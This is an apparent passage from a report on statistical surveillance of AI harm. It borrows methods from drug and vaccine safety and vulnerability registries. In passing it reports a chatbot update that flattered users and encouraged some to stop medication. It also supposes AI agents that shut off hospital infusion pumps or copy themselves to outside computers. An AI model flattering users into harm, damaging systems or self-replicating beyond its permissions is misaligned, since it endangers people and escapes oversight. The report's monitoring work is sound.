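The method assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. News-based registries violate this assumption. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both depend largely on press coverage, so an event that makes headlines is likely to enter both, and one that no journalist covers is likely to enter neither. Suppose there are really 300 events, and the two registries list 60 and 50 as before but share 40 because their editors read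 the same newspapers. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. Since the lists contain 70 different events, this estimate implies that the registries missed five events, when they missed 230.

Two sources that don't rely on the press, such as a complaints form and hospital records, can still overlap too much if both are better at finding serious harm. Analysing serious and minor events separately can correct for this:

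| Events | True number | Complaints form | Hospital records | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Minor | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 2 | 1,000 |
| All together | 1,100 | 100 | 80 | 22 | 364 |

In this invented example, the estimate from pooled events misses two thirds of them. The separate estimates add up to the right total, but the one for minor events is based on only two matches. The sources must also cover the same period and use the same definition of an event. A registry that accepts near misses can't be matched directly with one that requires actual harm.

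### Self-driving cars: news against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare an AI registry with a more complete source. Companies that test them on public roads in California must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and the cars' autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these records with incidents in the AI Incident Database, which co-author Sean McGregor developed.

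The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. News often appears weeks after an event, so the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.20, at a shift of two months, and no shift produced a statistically significant correlation.

They then used the size and trend of each count to assign every month to one of six risk phases. These range from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to persistent or controlled harm. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The resulting kappa of 0.06 means there was almost no agreement beyond chance.

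| | AI Incident Database | California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Events per month | 0–4 | 0–22 |
| Months classed as "no evidenced occurrence" | 46 of 85 | None |
| Turning points detected | 3 | 5, of which 2 match |
| After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 | Incidents rose slightly | Cruise's collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none |

News coverage can make risk appear to rise when it has fallen. Cruise stopped driving its cars after one struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. The cars then had almost no collisions, but heavy press coverage made their risk appear to increase slightly in the database.

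The exact figures need checking. The paper gives the comparison period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but reports results for 85. It also gives zero as the DMV's monthly minimum but states that every month had at least one collision. These errors probably don't hide a strong correlation, but they make the reported correlation unreliable to two decimal places.

The comparison also understates how well the database covers the incidents it is meant to record. California counts every collision, including minor bumps, while the database records notable incidents from anywhere. Its self-driving category includes allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software and a wildfire incident in which a navigation app was implicated. The low agreement is therefore partly due to the two sources recording different things. Still, the database had 75 incidents in more than ten years,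 while the California records contained 793 collisions. Even if all 75 had been Californian collisions, they would have made up less than a tenth of the California total.

Abraham and colleagues used the mileage data to calculate an incident rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database listed 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile declined. The researchers take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the incidents. That may be true, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the rate divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. Dividing California's collisions by California's miles would give a more meaningful rate.

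Because the statistics performed badly, the researchers recommend that experts interpret the incidents using their knowledge of the industry. To demonstrate this, they read the reports themselves and identified the important changes as Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023. But they already knew the companies' history and did not convene an independent panel, so whether experts could do this for an unfamiliar technology remains untested.

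### Deepfakes: a rate without a real denominator

Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used the number of GitHub users who had starred (roughly, bookmarked) eight popular deepfake tools as a stand-in. They halved the weight of each star every two years. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

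The number of incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted figures had already risen in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The rise appeared under many settings, but its date varied. In the paper's checks, it moved to February 2022 or September 2021, and with more segments, the main jump came in January 2023.

The results for 2025 show how much the adjusted risk depends on the stand-in for use. From February to September, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because the index of stars had grown so much. Deepfakes may have become less harmful per use, or stars may have grown faster than use, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which. The index also excludes people who make deepfakes with commercial apps and includes programmers who never make any.

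Even the label for the years after March 2022 depends on the scheme. In the six-phase version, they were "endemic mitigated", meaning persistent but under some control. In a simpler version, they were "endemic unmitigated", which the researchers preferred because they saw no evidence that any measure had structurally reduced the risk. A government might respond very differently to the two labels.

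### Does constant under-reporting cancel out?

If the reporting rate is constant, it cancels out of the PRR, so under-reporting doesn't affect the ratio. The invented registry can illustrate when this condition holds.

Suppose Assistant A caused 400 self-harm events and 9,600 others, and all other products together caused 1,900 self-harm events and 188,100 others. If people report 10% of each group, the registry receives the counts from the earlier example and the PRR is 4.0. The table shows the effect of changing the reporting rates while the harm stays the same.

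| What people report | A: self-harm / other | Other products: self-harm / other | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of everything | 40 / 960 | 190 / 18,810 | 4.0 |
| 20% of everything about A, 10% about other products | 80 / 1,920 | 190 / 18,810 | 4.0 |
| 40% of self-harm and 10% of the rest, for all products | 160 / 960 | 760 / 18,810 | 3.7 |
| 40% of self-harm for A only, 10% of everything else | 160 / 960 | 190 / 18,810 | 14.3 |
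| 2.5% of self-harm for A only, 10% of everything else | 10 / 960 | 190 / 18,810 | 1.03 |

Under-reporting cancels out if it varies only between products. If it varies only between kinds of harm, it cancels out of the ROR in this example, which stays at 4.1, and nearly cancels out of the PRR. It does not cancel out when people are unusually willing or unwilling to report one kind of harm from one product. A news story about A and self-harm could produce the fourth row. If A's maker settled self-harm cases privately on condition that families kept quiet, that could produce the last row, where the signal disappears. Similar effects can occur when products attract different groups of users who report harm at different rates.

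Even constant under-reporting delays detection. If a registry needs three reports before it tests a product for a particular harm, and victims report 6% of events, about 50 events will occur on average before the test. If victims report 18%, about 17 will. Under-reporting also never cancels out of an estimate of how many people a product has harmed.

### What is the equivalent of a mile for a chatbot?

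A useful exposure denominator counts the opportunities for a particular harm. Miles work for collisions because a car that drives twice as far has roughly twice as many chances to crash. For chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files), the right measure depends on the harm.

| Denominator | Harm it suits | Who could count it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
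| Monthly users | Harm that builds up, such as emotional dependence | The app's operator | Treats someone who asks one question like someone who chats all day |
| Conversations about a topic | Dangerous advice on that topic | Whoever stores the conversations | Someone or something has to classify private messages |
| Tasks an agent attempts | Tasks that go wrong | The agent's operator | A task may take one step or a thousand |
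| Actions with outside effects, such as payments or deletions | Financial loss, lost data | The operator, and sometimes the bank or service affected | Companies may define an action differently |

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose two agents each wrongly delete files 20 times, the first over a million tasks and the second over 200,000. The second agent's error rate per task is five times as high. But if the first performs two file operations per task and the second performs 50, they perform 2 million and 10 million operations in total, and the first agent's error rate per operation is five times as high.

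Companies hold most of this information. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers already run automated classifiers on users' messages and the system's answers to find harmful content. A provider could probably adapt these tools to count conversations about medication. It could then publish a monthly total without revealing what anyone wrote, although classifying the messages would still raise privacy concerns.

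But no single company has all the relevant data. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be spread among cloud providers, developers and the apps that use a model's output. The company that supplies a model to a pharmacy's chatbot may know how much text it processed but not how many customers asked about insulin. If people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, its developer may have no usage data. Download counts would then have the same weakness as GitHub stars.

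Without company data, a registry could survey the public. Suppose it asks 20,000 adults, and 2,000 say they asked a chatbot about medication in the past month. Fifty say the advice harmed them, and three of those say they reported it to the registry. The registry could then make a rough estimate that 10% of adults ask chatbots about medication in a given month, and that 6% of those harmed report it. People may misremember or blame the chatbot wrongly, and a rate based on three reports is very uncertain. A survey of this size would probably find no victims of a harm that affects one user in 100,000, so the registry would still need the companies' figures.

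## When should accumulating reports raise an alarm?

With figures on how much people use a product, registry staff can estimate how many reports to expect and watch for an excess. They must then decide how large an excess justifies an investigation. An ordinary significance test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if staff run it once, so repeating it every day as new reports arrive raises the chance of a false alarm.

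A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong, provided that staff fix the amount of data beforehand. Each further check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) describes a simulation in which an analyst tests a fair coin for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. In 16.5% of runs, at least one of the five tests wrongly found a bias. The rate would have been 23% if the tests were independent, but it is lower because each check reuses the earlier tosses.

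*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that an analyst who never stops checking is practically certain to raise a false alarm at some point. Unlucky runs keep occurring, and one eventually crosses the threshold. The figures may look normal again the next day, but staff will already have raised the alarm.

### Ten thousand tests at once

Testing thousands of product-complaint pairs increases the number of false alarms, as it does in disproportionality analysis. If staff test 10,000 pairs once each at the 5% level and none reflects a real link, they get about 500 false alarms. If they tested every pair five times as reports accumulated, they would get false alarms for about 1,650 pairs, assuming the error rate from the coin simulation applied.

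The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each pair must then pass at the 0.0005% level, so the chance of any false alarm among all 10,000 stays below 5%. This makes weak but real problems much harder to detect, and it does not correct for repeated checks unless staff count every check as another test.

### Sequential tests for vaccines

Vaccine safety researchers needed a test they could repeat every week. The Vaccine Safety Datalink links the records of several American healthcare organisations with more than 9 million members. Unlike a database of spontaneous reports, it records how many people received each vaccine, so researchers can calculate how many cases of an illness to expect by chance.

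Its standard method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula. The test compares how well two explanations fit the number of cases so far: that the vaccine adds no risk, or that it multiplies the risk by whatever factor fits best. When there are more cases than expected, the score is:

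Score = (expected − observed) + observed × ln(observed / expected)

Researchers decide in advance how long to continue, and calculate a threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%. For example, if they plan to stop once the expected number of cases reaches 20, and require at least three cases before any alarm, the threshold is 3.29. If they expect 4 cases by a certain week and observe 10, the score is 3.16 and there is no alarm. An eleventh case would raise the score to 4.13 and trigger one. An ordinary 5% test, run only once, would have raised an alarm at 9 cases, so in this example checking every week means that an alarm requires two more cases.

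Without a minimum number of cases, MaxSPRT can raise an alarm after a single early case. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring more cases can make detection faster on average, because it allows a lower threshold later. For a vaccine that doubles the risk, requiring three cases instead of one raised the chance of detection from 92% to 94% and shortened the average wait by about 5%. They suggest a minimum of three to six cases.

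The method's best-known success concerns MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. American advisers had recommended it over giving the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. From 2007, researchers checked six possible side effects every week. After about 43,000 doses, they found roughly twice as many febrile seizures (fits caused by fever) 7 to 10 days after MMRV as after the separate injections, according to *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*. The advisers dropped their preference for MMRV in February 2008. They also considered a study by the manufacturer, Merck, and that MMRV was in short supply while the separate vaccines were available, according to a notice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

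The researchers kept monitoring until they had data on 83,107 children who had received MMRV. The risk was still about double, which meant one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses.

### Why most of the alarms were false

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of monitoring in which the Vaccine Safety Datalink tracked five vaccines, each for five to seven outcomes. Ten signals appeared. One, for the measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (MMRV) vaccine, led to a change in national policy, and the other nine turned out to be spurious.

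Chance alone probably doesn't explain nine false alarms. Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, one or two would be typical. Yih and colleagues also blame problems that a sequential test doesn't correct for: poor estimates of the normal rate, unsuitable comparison groups, errors in medical records, and changes over time in how often an illness occurred or how doctors coded it.

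In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) measured such errors using 93 negative controls, which are conditions that the 2009 swine flu vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. Comparing vaccinated people with patients from the previous year produced errors that varied widely in size and mostly made the vaccine look worse. Correcting for these errors changed the results more than MaxSPRT's correction for repeated checks did. More data would not have helped, because a larger sample makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove systematic error.

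An AI registry could run the same check after a chatbot update. If complaints about billing rise as much as complaints about medical advice, the cause may be more users or a new complaint button.

Early figures can also be misleading. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) describes an early signal that the shingles vaccine Shingrix raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, fivefold. The increase did not last as monitoring continued. Early recipients of a vaccine may be at higher risk than later ones, and publicity may also affect the early figures.

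Gandhi and colleagues, who work for Pfizer, reviewed 18 studies that used this kind of monitoring and found none on products other than vaccines. They note that a vaccination happens on a known day and that many of its side effects appear within a few weeks. Someone who talks to a companion app every evening has no single day of exposure to count from, so the method would suit sudden harm after an update better than dependence that develops over months.

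Outside registries also lack the usage records needed to calculate an expected count. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, a study of pelvic mesh implants, based its expected count on reports about other devices and used MaxSPRT alongside the PRR and the IC. A registry of AI harm could do the same, but the result would have the same weaknesses as the PRR and the IC, including masking.

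### Which users are over-represented?

Dai and colleagues designed a sequential test to detect groups of users who suffer more harm from a system than others do. The test checks whether a group's share of reports is more than β (beta) times its share of users, where β is a chosen factor. If teenagers make up 10% of an app's users and β is 2, the test checks for evidence that they send more than 20% of the reports.

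One version works like a series of bets. The registry starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group. With *s* as the group's share of users and λ (lambda) as the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, each report multiplies the money by:

Report from the group: 1 + λ(1 − β*s*)

Report from anyone else: 1 − λβ*s*

In the teenage example with λ = 1, a report from a teenager multiplies the money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If teenagers send 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. On average, the bet loses money if their share is below 20% and makes money only if it is above 20%. Dai and colleagues adjust λ after each report, using only the reports so far, so that the money grows quickly when a group is over-represented.

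The test raises an alarm when the logarithm of the money reaches ln(number of groups / α), where α (alpha) is the acceptable chance of at least one false alarm. With 29 groups and an α of 10%, the threshold is ln(290) = 5.67, which means $1 has grown to $290. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290. Across 29 groups, the total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 29 / 290, or 10%. This limit holds for a game of any length, so the threshold stays the same however often staff check.

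If teenagers in fact sent half of all reports, the money would grow by about 20% per report on average, and the alarm would come after about 31 reports.

### From over-representation to risk

A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it complains more readily. Dai and colleagues prove how to separate the two, given an assumption about reporting. Dividing a group's share of reports by its share of users gives the rate at which its members report, relative to the average user. That relative rate is the product of two factors: how much more harm the group suffers, and how many more reports it files for each case of harm. So if over-representation is at least β, and the group files at most *b* times the average number of reports per case, then:

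Relative risk ≥ β / *b*

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and at least 17.5% of reports, an excess of 1.75. If it over-reports by at most 25%, its risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If it might over-report by as much as 75%, the bound falls to 1, and the excess no longer shows that the group's risk is above average. A registry can't estimate *b* from the reports alone, so it has to use other evidence, such as a survey, or assume a value.

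### Myocarditis and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tested their method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex and ran the test on the reports in the order they arrived. Besides the betting test, they tried two versions of a simpler test that compares a group's report count with a rising threshold. One version guarantees its false alarm rate exactly. The other relies on an approximation for large samples, so they did not let it raise an alarm before the 25th report. The table shows the number of reports each test needed and the date in 2021 when it would have raised the alarm.

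| Test | Men aged 18–29, β = 2 | Men aged 18–29, β = 3 | Boys aged 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple test, approximate | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |
| Simple test, exact | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |

Every test flagged young men first. Boys were flagged later, partly because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. Later studies confirmed that myocarditis mainly affected young men, so the first flag was correct even though it was based on very few reports.

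The second trial used real mortgage decisions but simulated complaints. It defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio and covered 115 groups by age, sex and race. At β = 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 638 complaints to flag its first group when financially healthy applicants complained most. It needed only 403 when complaints were less reliable because applicants in the worst financial position complained most. The true relative risk of the flagged group averaged 1.70 in the first case and 1.65 in the second.

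The choice of β made a much larger difference. When healthy applicants complained most, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average wait from 638 complaints to more than 16,000. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and testing again at higher values, which their method allows without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

### What the test assumes

The researchers chose myocarditis because they already knew about the problem. They suggest that a registry could have made the same choice in early 2021, when doctors were publishing case studies. A registry without such a clue would have to test many conditions at once. With 500 conditions and 29 groups, it would run 14,500 tests, and the threshold would rise from 5.67 to 11.9. In the teenage example, the wait would only roughly double, from 31 reports to 65. But for rare conditions, even 31 reports could take years to arrive.

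The registry also needs each group's share of users, but not the total number. A public survey could therefore supply the shares for a chatbot, though errors in the survey would carry over into the test. If teenagers are 12% of users but the survey estimate is 8%, they will seem over-represented by a factor of 1.5 even if nothing is wrong. The vaccine trial had a similar weakness. The government data gave vaccination rates by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so the researchers multiplied the separate shares.

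A comparison between groups cannot detect a fault that affects everyone equally. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that made it flatter users and encourage some to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. If the flattery affected all ages alike, no age group's share of complaints would have risen.

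Groups can also be based on something other than demographics. The earlier paper suggests grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, and the equivalent for AI is the model version. If a new version handles half of all conversations but accounts for 90% of complaints, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.8. This test works only while the old version is still in use, because once everyone has the new one, its share of both conversations and complaints is 100%. A company could make the test possible by introducing updates gradually and publishing how much each version is used.

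### When a batch of reports arrives together

The test also assumes that reports are independent. Dai and colleagues note that they can relax this assumption but must still restrict how reports depend on one another. Suppose someone submits ten false complaints in a row in the name of teenagers. At 1.8 per report, $1 becomes 1.8¹⁰, or $357, which is above the $290 threshold. If teenagers' true share were 20%, ten independent reports would all come from them only about once in ten million times, so the batch counts as overwhelming evidence. Ten genuine complaints from a school about one incident would have the same effect.

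One fix is to count each batch as a single bet. Each multiplier is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, like the payout from a fair $1 bet. The average of several e-values is still a valid e-value, even if they depend on one another (*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, 2026). Staff can therefore average the ten multipliers instead of multiplying them, so the batch turns $1 into $1.80 instead of $357. If six of the ten complaints came from teenagers and four from adults, the multiplier would be (6 × 1.8 + 4 × 0.8) / 10 = 1.4.

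Staff should define batches by features such as the account, the network address or shared wording, and apply the same rule to every group of users. If they combined only adults' reports, teenagers would appear over-represented. Averaging the reports in a batch slows the response to real clusters, because reports of ten children harmed at one school would count as one bet.

This limits the influence of any batch that staff recognise, but it doesn't restore the guarantee against false alarms, because a forger who sends ten seemingly unrelated complaints still gets ten bets. Staff therefore have to read the complaints before acting on an alarm.

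Staff often recognise a batch only weeks later, so a registry may merge duplicates and remove forgeries after it has already tested the reports. Sequential tests usually assume that the data in earlier checks stay unchanged, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*. These corrections break that assumption. The registry could hold reports back from the test until staff have looked for duplicates, much as some studies in the Vaccine Safety Datalink wait 12 weeks for records to become complete. That would often be too long for an AI product that changes every month.

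### Accepting a known share of false alarms

A registry can control the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. At a rate of 10%, staff who receive 100 alarms can expect about ten to be false. Trying to avoid even one false alarm is unnecessarily strict if an alarm only adds a case to a reading list.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, explain a rule called e-BH, which works with e-values such as the money in the betting test. Staff rank all pairs by their e-values, then find the longest list, starting from the top, that meets this condition:

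Length of list × lowest e-value on it ≥ number of pairs tested / accepted rate

With 10,000 pairs and a rate of 10%, the product must reach 100,000. A single pair would need an e-value of 100,000 to qualify alone, as it would under the Bonferroni correction at the same 10%. But if 100 pairs have e-values of at least 1,000, all 100 qualify. Each pair can qualify with a lower e-value when many pairs show strong evidence.

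The guarantee holds even if the pairs are related, as they often are in a registry. One faulty update may produce complaints about medical advice, legal advice and invented sources at once. But each e-value must be valid, so e-BH doesn't protect against forged reports.

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested e-BH on AI systems that search for patterns in other models' behaviour. Without correction, between 40% and 95% of the patterns these systems reported were false. With e-BH, the false share fell to around the 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer true patterns for the same number of queries. Part of this drop came from using half the queries to look for patterns and the other half to test them on fresh data.

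Registry staff should likewise separate noticing a pattern from testing it. If someone reading March's complaints notices that a tutoring app often insults children, staff should test the idea on complaints that arrive from April onwards. The March complaints prompted the idea, so they would make it look better supported than it is.

A false discovery rate of 10% or even 30% may be reasonable for an internal reading list. A registry that automatically publishes warnings needs a stricter rule, since each false alarm could damage a company that has done nothing wrong.

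### When one report is enough

All these tests need reports to accumulate before they can raise an alarm. That is sensible when a single report gives little evidence of the cause and waiting does limited harm. Neither condition holds if a hospital reports that an AI agent switched off its infusion pumps. The hospital's logs may be enough to establish what happened without any statistics, and a rule that requires three reports would delay the alarm until two more hospitals had reported the same failure.

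MaxSPRT can raise an alarm after a single case if the event is rare enough. With the same planned end as in the earlier example but no minimum number of cases, this happens if the expected number of cases so far is below about 0.01. But nobody can reliably estimate the normal rate of an event that has never happened before.

A registry should send any credible report of a catastrophic event straight to an investigator, whatever the statistics show. It should list such events in advance, and the list might include deaths, an attack on a power grid, and an AI agent that copies itself to outside computers. Even if only one such report in twenty were genuine and each took ten hours to check, investigators would spend 200 hours per real catastrophe, which is little time for a chance to prevent the next one.

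The exception is an obvious target for forgers, since a false report of a catastrophe would get immediate attention. "Credible" should therefore mean that the report has passed a quick check. Staff could call the hospital on its published number and ask whether the pumps stopped and whether it uses the named system. They should not wait for the AI company to confirm the event, since the company may not know about it yet. If the hospital confirms that the pumps stopped, the investigation should begin even if nobody knows yet whether the agent caused this.

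## Which reports should people read first?

Suppose a registry of AI harm receives 10,000 reports in a month. Only 100 of them describe serious harm, and staff have time to read 500. If they choose reports at random, they will find about five of the serious ones.

Even a fairly crude filter would do much better. Suppose a program flags 80 of the 100 serious reports, a recall of 80%, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, for a total of 80 + 495 = 575 flagged reports. Reading a random 500 of these would uncover about 70 serious cases, fourteen times as many as reading 500 reports without a filter. Staff would still miss about 30 serious cases, with about ten among the 75 flagged reports they have no time to read and 20 among the 9,425 unflagged reports.

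Intake requirements can reduce the number of reports, and a credible report of a catastrophe should be read first, but someone still has to decide the order of the rest.

### How drug safety teams set the order

Teams that screen drug databases mostly rank drug-event pairs, each backed by a few reports. Seriousness counts for a lot, so European agencies review their list of medically important events first. Novelty also matters, since a reaction already in the package leaflet is less urgent than one nobody has described. Completeness affects whether a reviewer can judge the case. Geographic spread helps because reports from four countries are unlikely to come from a single clinic or lawsuit.

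Some researchers combine such features by adding up points. *Generational safety profiles of BTK inhibitors*, a study of a group of blood cancer drugs, scores each pair on reporting frequency, statistical strength, clinical seriousness and relevance to monitoring. But a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another, so in an AI registry, 200 well-documented billing errors might outrank three sketchy reports of suicide.

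The Uppsala Monitoring Centre avoids this by leaving seriousness out of the sum. Its staff first decide which events are serious enough to consider, then rank only those by the strength of the evidence.

### vigiRank

The centre has ranked pairs since 2014 with a score that Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, put to the test. For each pair, a program looks at five things:

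- whether the event appears with the drug disproportionately often
- how many reports have a completeness score of at least 0.9
- how many arrived in the last three years
- how many include a written account of what happened
- how many countries have more reports of the pair than expected

It multiplies each by a weight estimated from past data and adds the results to a starting value of −3.45. A logistic formula then turns the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

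Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In a made-up example, a pair has eight reports. Three are complete, three are recent, three include a written account, and four countries have more reports than expected. The pair is also reported disproportionately often. The total is −1.45, which converts to a score of 0.19. A pair with only disproportionality scores 0.023, and the highest possible score is 0.34.

In May 2014 the centre's staff used the score to rank pairs of a new drug and an event on a list of critical terms. Each pair had at most 30 reports from at least two countries. Staff worked down from the top, and experts examined the most promising pairs in depth. Caster and colleagues compared the results with those from 2009 to 2013, when staff checked similar pairs as soon as the lower bound of the IC rose above zero.

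| | vigiRank | Disproportionality alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs staff checked | 194 | 1,592 |
| Pairs experts examined in depth | 18 (9%) | 215 (14%) |
| Signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| Pairs checked per signal | 32 | 84 |

So each signal took less than half as many checks. The experts saved even more work, examining three pairs in depth per signal instead of eleven.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Six signals are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 7%. The centre had also changed its staff and working methods between the two periods. Most importantly, staff read only the top of the vigiRank list but checked every pair that crossed the IC threshold. The top of almost any sensible ranking has a higher yield than the whole list, and Caster and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gain. The test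 also doesn't show how many signals were among the lower-ranked pairs that nobody checked.

Caster and colleagues expect the method to transfer best if the new database estimates its own weights rather than copying them, which requires a stock of past signals. A new AI registry has none, so it would have to start with weights chosen by hand and revise them as its investigators confirm or dismiss cases. It would also need a substitute for geographic spread. Makers usually update a chatbot everywhere at once, so the number of unconnected reporters would probably be more informative than the number of countries.

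### When the NVD stopped analysing everything

Vulnerability registries have had to make harsher choices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, used to have analysts "enrich" every CVE entry with details such as a severity score and the affected products. The analysts almost entirely stopped in February 2024 because the contract for this work had lapsed.

NIST promised to clear the resulting backlog by the end of September 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), meeting that deadline would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, and NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. Even a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed only about 5,300. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in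 June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025.

Working faster didn't solve the problem. NIST (2026) reported enriching nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions had risen 263% since 2020, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. The inspector general expects more than 60,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, which would add about 18,000 entries to the backlog at the 2025 pace. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

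On 15 April 2026 NIST therefore began to give priority to three groups of entries, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* sets out:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as operating systems, web browsers and backup programs

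Everything else still gets an entry, but NIST marks it as lowest priority and doesn't schedule an analysis. NIST applied the same label to all backlogged entries from before March 2026. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter had already supplied one.

Apart from known exploitation, the rule depends on who uses the software and what it does, not on how severe the flaw is. It therefore covers a minor bug in a web browser but not a severe one in a booking system used only by private dentists. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss high-impact flaws, and lets anyone request an analysis by email. Such requests help only if someone has noticed the flaw and understood its importance, which is harder without the analysis.

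Severity scores would have been an unreliable basis for the rule anyway. The inspector general's office had pairs of its cybersecurity specialists independently score 69 vulnerabilities using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The two specialists in a pair gave identical ratings for only eight vulnerabilities (12%), and an AI model was about as inconsistent. The test was strict because a CVSS rating has several parts and a difference in any one counted as a disagreement. NIST also replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check each other's scores.

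A priority rule doesn't guarantee that staff will act quickly. NIST put known exploited flaws first during the backlog, but the Office of Inspector General found that analysts were late in enriching 34% of a group of 226 such flaws. The office counted anything over one weekday as late, a standard it set because NIST had none. Federal agencies have two weeks to fix such a flaw, and each day of delay uses up some of that time. A registry that ranks reports should also set a deadline for each rank.

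### What does a rule based on known exploitation miss?

Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* estimates that attackers use only about 6% of published flaws. It therefore makes sense to read reports about those flaws first, but a list of known attacks is always incomplete and somewhat out of date.

*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 flaws in CISA's catalogue and 4,599 in a list by the security company VulnCheck, which includes CISA's. More than 3,000 flaws that VulnCheck considers exploited would therefore not meet NIST's first criterion, though many may qualify under the other two. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, mentions evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 vulnerabilities in a typical month. These sources use different standards of evidence, but CISA's catalogue covers a minority of the exploited flaws by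 either of the larger counts.

Known-exploited status also comes late, because a flaw qualifies only after someone has suffered an attack. According to Cyentia, half of the flaws that attackers eventually use are first exploited within 139 days of publication. The other half look harmless for longer.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine learning model that estimates, every day and for each CVE entry, the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes the scores. Version 5 appeared in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by Empirical Security, a company whose team helped create the system, describes it as a 23% improvement.

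In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested how well the previous version serves a team that can't examine every vulnerability. They took 38,368 vulnerabilities published between March and December 2025 and reconstructed the scores each had 30 days after publication. They assumed the team could examine only 5% of them, or 1,919, and checked which ones CISA added to its catalogue over the following 180 days.

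| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Later added to CISA's catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by reading the highest CVSS scores | 5 | 4 |
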